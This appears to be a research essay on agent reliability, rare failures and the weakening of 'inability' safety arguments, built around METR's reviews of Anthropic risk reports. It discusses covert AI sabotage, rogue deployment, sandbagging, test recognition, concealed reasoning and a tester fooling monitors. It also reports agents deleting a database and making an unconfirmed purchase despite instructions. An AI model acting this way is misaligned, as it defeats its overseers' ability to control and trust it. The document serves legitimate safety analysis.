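In each pair, the newer model failed about half as many families as the older one, though fewer refusals account for a little of Fable's improvement. At least one earlier model had failed each prompt, so these failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions, but none of the four models in the table was used to choose the prompts. The human testers got 90.8% of the original prompts right.

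The failures that remained were mostly repeated errors on the same prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of prompts and all four right on 97.5%. It had almost no random slips left, but it got about 2% of prompts wrong nearly every time. Its success on similar prompts was a poor guide to these failures. In most families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on only one of the four similar prompts and answered the other three correctly on every run. In one family, 15 of the 18 models tested failed on the same prompt while mostly solving its near-copies.

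A long tail would look like this, though it shrank quickly between these releases. The failures are also mostly visual. Misread images caused about 73% of wrong answers, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and rule-following families even when all 16 tries had to succeed. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on those families from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. An agent that works with code and text would run into fewer of these failures than one that has to look at a screen.

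Agents remain much less consistent on long tasks than models are on single questions. On *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine, the success rate is about 31 percentage points lower when all five tries must succeed than when at least one must.

Agents also meet conditions that benchmark designers usually leave out. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares ordinary tasks with versions that have added hazards. The five models that did best on the ordinary versions fell from 92.9% to 46.3% on the hazardous ones. Even with the best of four tries, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 44% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 93% of the ordinary ones on one try. This is the best evidence here for a persistent tail of failures, because it suggests that an agent close to perfect on clean tasks can still be unready for unusual conditions. But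 the paper covers only one generation of models, so it can't show how fast that weakness is shrinking.

### The example of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the usual example of a technology delayed by rare failures. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a van that steered itself for about 98% of the journey, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the van's trip.

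Much of that time went into handling rare situations. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a woman after another car had thrown her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

Rare failures did not stop the deployment of self-driving cars for good. By early 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, and by its own analysis its cars had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. New failures kept appearing at that scale. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars stuck at dead traffic lights.

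It also takes a long time to prove that such a system is safe. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, a company would need to drive it about 250 million miles without a death.

The comparison with Waymo supports the idea that going from 98% to dependable work can take much longer than reaching 98%. But it is a poor guide to how many years AI agents will need, because Waymo also had to wait for cheaper sensors, faster computers and permission from regulators. A software agent can also often practise on a copy and test its work before anything irreversible happens, while a car can't undo a collision.

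Agents also face a lower standard for use than self-driving taxis. Nobody would sell a taxi that completed only half its journeys, but people already use agents with that success rate, and attackers don't need a permit to use them. However, Waymo limits its cars to areas it has prepared for and has staff who can advise a stuck car. An agent trying to survive on strangers' computers would have neither advantage, so its last failures might take longer to eliminate than a taxi's.

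### What a persistent tail would protect against

A long tail of failures is most protective when one error would ruin the project, but even then a developer can't rely on it unless failures are still fairly common. Suppose an AI saboteur must make 50 changes to its employer's code without a mistake. If it gets each change right 95% of the time, it has an 8% chance of finishing. At 99% the chance is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%.

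The saboteur may also be able to choose when to act. Suppose it would fail at 10 of 100 opportunities. If it skips the 20 riskiest, and these include eight of the ten failures, its success rate on the remaining 80 is 97.5% instead of 90%. The safety margin therefore depends partly on how well agents can predict their own failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they haven't become noticeably better at telling which tasks they got wrong. An agent with this weakness would also find it hard to avoid the actions it is most likely to get wrong.

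An agent's last failures offer little protection where an occasional success is enough, and the more reliable of two agents isn't always the more dangerous. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. If the same pattern held for harmful work, Astra would be the greater worry for covert projects, and Opus 5.5 for attacks that someone can repeat and check.

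Rare failures are also harmful in themselves. Rabanser and colleagues report that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Even a very low failure rate matters at scale. If agents did ten million tasks a day and one in 100,000 caused serious damage, there would be 100 such accidents a day. If the rate then halved while use tripled, there would be 150. By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration's target for aircraft is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

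These last failures can also weaken safeguards, because developers use AI models to monitor other models. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to fail on the same prompts. If monitors also share failures in this way, adding a second monitor from another company may help little.

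## Have safety arguments from weak autonomy held up?

The conclusions have held up better than the reasoning behind them. Between October 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic argued several times that the catastrophic risk from its models was low or very low, partly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed five of these arguments and agreed with the conclusion every time. But it twice found the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it thought the models might already have passed a warning threshold Anthropic had set.

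### The first sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial run of a report that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later require. Until then, the policy had mostly dealt with people misusing models. In the report, Bowman and colleagues considered whether a model acting on its own might contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low, but not fully negligible". Their argument relied only partly on limited capability, because they were only moderately confident that Opus 4 was incapable of complex covert sabotage.

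METR read drafts of Anthropic's report with and without redactions and agreed with its conclusion (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic had also extended that conclusion to future models, within certain limits. A safety argument based on a model's inability applies to its successor only if the successor isn't much more capable, and the longest time horizon METR had measured more than tripled between August 2025 and February 2026.

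### From tests to a survey

The model with that longer horizon was Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on it in March and accepted that the risk was very low. The evidence included METR's own estimate of the model's time horizon and early results from several unreleased tests. METR also read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report.

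A second review of Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), followed in May. By then, the model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations, so they could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff instead.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't do this couldn't fully automate AI research. The company treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, so it concluded that the risk from automating research in those fields was also very low.

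METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants had originally given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It stated that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could still have biased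 the result.

The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Staff first read that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted the accuracy of such judgments, because its own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's reports of AI's effect on their work.

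METR's most serious objection would apply even to a perfect survey. AI could speed up AI progress enormously without full automation, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose only the overall direction. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

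Months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but such evidence arrives only after a model's release, so a company doesn't have it when deciding whether to let its own staff use a new model. Covert sabotage and automated research first become possible during that internal use. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

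### Four companies in one assessment

METR decided in late 2025 to start assessing whole companies. In its November progress report, METR (2025) set the goal of regularly judging whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. A company-level assessment can include models that the public never sees, and can consider what the agents have access to and who monitors them.

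The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 piloted this approach. In it, METR relied on inability as a safeguard only against the larger harm, a highly robust rogue deployment by the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary of the report, states that METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment. It also states that agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion, compared with about 90% for human experts. That gap is a modest safety margin, given that METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

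The report also excluded indirect ways of undermining human control, so METR's finding about rogue deployments doesn't rule out that agents could have done harm by more gradual or less visible means.

### Mythos 5 and the August risk report

In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability, but didn't find one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. In September, it reached a similar judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2.

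This was a significant change for the inability argument. When a model fails a suitable test, the developer has direct evidence of a limit. With Mythos 5, METR had to infer the limit from the trend in earlier models and a few examples of poor judgement.

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered its models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2 that Anthropic has no plans to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

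Anthropic built the misalignment argument from eight claims, the first of which was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also listed four ways in which the argument might be wrong:

- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believed.
- Relevant abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.
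- Some misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be more harmful and harder to find than expected.

The first two directly threaten the use of limited capability as a safety margin. Strong covert capabilities would also undermine Anthropic's evidence about the models' goals. The company would then depend heavily on its safeguards, but it claimed only that they were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from severe misalignment it didn't know about.

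Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". It did so with noticeably less conviction than in February, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

### Two reviews in the autumn

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but only as their best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

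Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company hadn't made public suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report, so a fuller one might have found better evidence as well as more problems. Still, Anthropic had presented several reasons for safety that looked independent, and the reviewers relied mostly on one of them.

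METR had much more access for its work on automated research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on this work, examined data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

That number matters because one of Anthropic's thresholds is that AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. In its November review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because research could be going twice as fast while people still choose its direction and can stop it.

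*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was more reassuring than the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

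METR's estimate doesn't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But AI was presumably already helping Anthropic before the acceleration, so its full effect could be larger.

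These estimates give poor support to an inability argument, which needs the highest plausible estimate to be below the dangerous level. The central estimate was about at the threshold, and the top of the range was well above it.

### Why inability has become harder to show

Longer tests could fix part of the problem, but writing them takes time. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. METR has since added harder tasks, but in November Kinniment and colleagues warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming more difficult to measure.

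Cheating makes even a clear pass hard to interpret. According to URIBurner, 16% of the successes on hard tasks in the Frontier Risk Report involved cheating. If an agent passed half of its runs and cheated in 16% of those passes, excluding them would lower its success rate from 50% to 42%. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the lower figure may understate what the agent can do.

A model could also fail tests on purpose. METR checked GPT-5 for this by having an AI system review the model's reasoning. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2025) that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and that OpenAI's answers to a checklist had made METR more confident in the test results. But METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

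Reading a model's reasoning can show whether a failure was genuine only if the reasoning is honest. If a developer grades a model on its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out thoughts that would lower its score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says one of the problems Anthropic disclosed in August was that the models' reasoning had been substantially exposed to grading pressure. This doesn't show that any model concealed a plan, but it makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence that a failure was genuine.

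A model can recognise a test without any such plan, and it may behave differently when it thinks its actions have no real effect. In Anthropic's simulated security tests, two newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly identifying their surroundings as simulated. If a model tries harder, holds back or takes more risks in tests, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use.

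Companies can also withhold the most important evidence from outsiders. In its November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see roughly what is missing but can't check whether METR interpreted it well.

Reviews also take so long that the strongest models may have changed by the time a review appears. The last column below shows how much the best time horizon would grow over each gap if it doubled every 3.6 months, METR's recent rate.

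| Argument under review | Date of the report or its cut-off | METR's review | Growth in the best horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 1.2 times |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Late February 2026 | 8 May | 1.6 times |
| Misalignment in Anthropic's July models | 15 July 2026 | 20 October | 1.8 times |
| Automated research by Anthropic's July models | 15 July 2026 | 5 November | 2 times |

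In the last case, a conclusion that depended on weak autonomy could have been correct in July but out of date by the time METR endorsed it. METR limited its conclusion to the July models. Anyone applying it to a November model would need to allow for nearly four months of progress.

### The record in the argument's favour

A defender of these arguments can point out that METR agreed with the conclusion in all five reviews. METR was willing to criticise Anthropic, so its agreement was not a formality. In May it found support for the conclusion outside the company's own report. In October, when it had lost confidence in much of the case for alignment and safeguards, it still considered limited capability a good enough reason to believe that the risk was low.

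Anthropic had the right to veto some of these reviews. But it removed nothing from the May or October 2026 reviews, and Jurkovic and colleagues said the process hadn't changed any of their conclusions.

No catastrophe has occurred either, although this is much weaker evidence than METR's agreement. If five assessments had each covered a separate 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all five safely would have been $0.9^5$, or 59%. We therefore can't tell from the outcome so far whether the risk was very low or high enough that most people would consider it intolerable. The break-ins of 2026 show that the models could cause harm well short of catastrophe, but they don't refute the assessments' conclusions, since none was a catastrophe.

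The five reviews are also not fully independent. METR wrote all of them, and several used the same kinds of test, so a mistake in how METR measures capability could have affected more than one.

The defence is strongest for models that have been tested, released and used for some time, and weakest for a new internal model, especially one that is a larger jump than the trend predicts.

### What would have to replace it

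Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a developer has to show that they won't try or that its safeguards would stop them. A rough calculation shows how much harder this makes the case. For one threat, the risk is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{not stopped})$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 10%, the chance that the model is able to carry it out is 1%, and the chance that safeguards fail is 20%. The risk is then 1 in 5,000. If the model improves until it has a 50% chance of being able to do it, the risk becomes 1 in 100. Alignment and safeguards together would have to become 50 times more effective to bring it back down. These numbers are invented, and the real change could be worse, since a more capable model would probably also be better at evading safeguards.

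Some of the best evidence about safeguards comes from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software. The researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR (2026) concluded in its June progress report that evading the monitors would be very hard for current models.

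That conclusion still relies on a limit to what models can do. Current models have to write out their thoughts to plan something complicated, whereas a person can keep a plan in mind. If models learned to plan an attack without writing anything suspicious, they would be in roughly the same position as the researcher, who succeeded.

Monitoring also has some of the same gaps as weak autonomy. URIBurner reports a catch rate of more than 80% in artificial scenarios. If a monitor catches each harmful action 80% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance of a plan going completely unnoticed is 20% with one such action and 0.03% with five. So monitoring could replace weak autonomy as protection against long covert projects if somebody responds to the alarms, but it would protect much less against a single quick, damaging act. It also has to cover every agent, and Mowshowitz's list of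 Anthropic's August disclosures includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

Evidence about alignment seems even less ready. METR concluded in October that Anthropic, which publishes more detail than most developers, could not confidently rule out misalignment. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmark.

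Cotra thinks it is premature to talk mainly about outside experts "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and no company has published a set that covers all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, and independent scientists could judge whether the investigators had done a good job.

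METR's reviews have moved only part of the way towards this. Its access improved from a single internal report in October to 11 weeks of data and interviews in November, but Anthropic didn't allow it to publish most of the evidence it found most useful.
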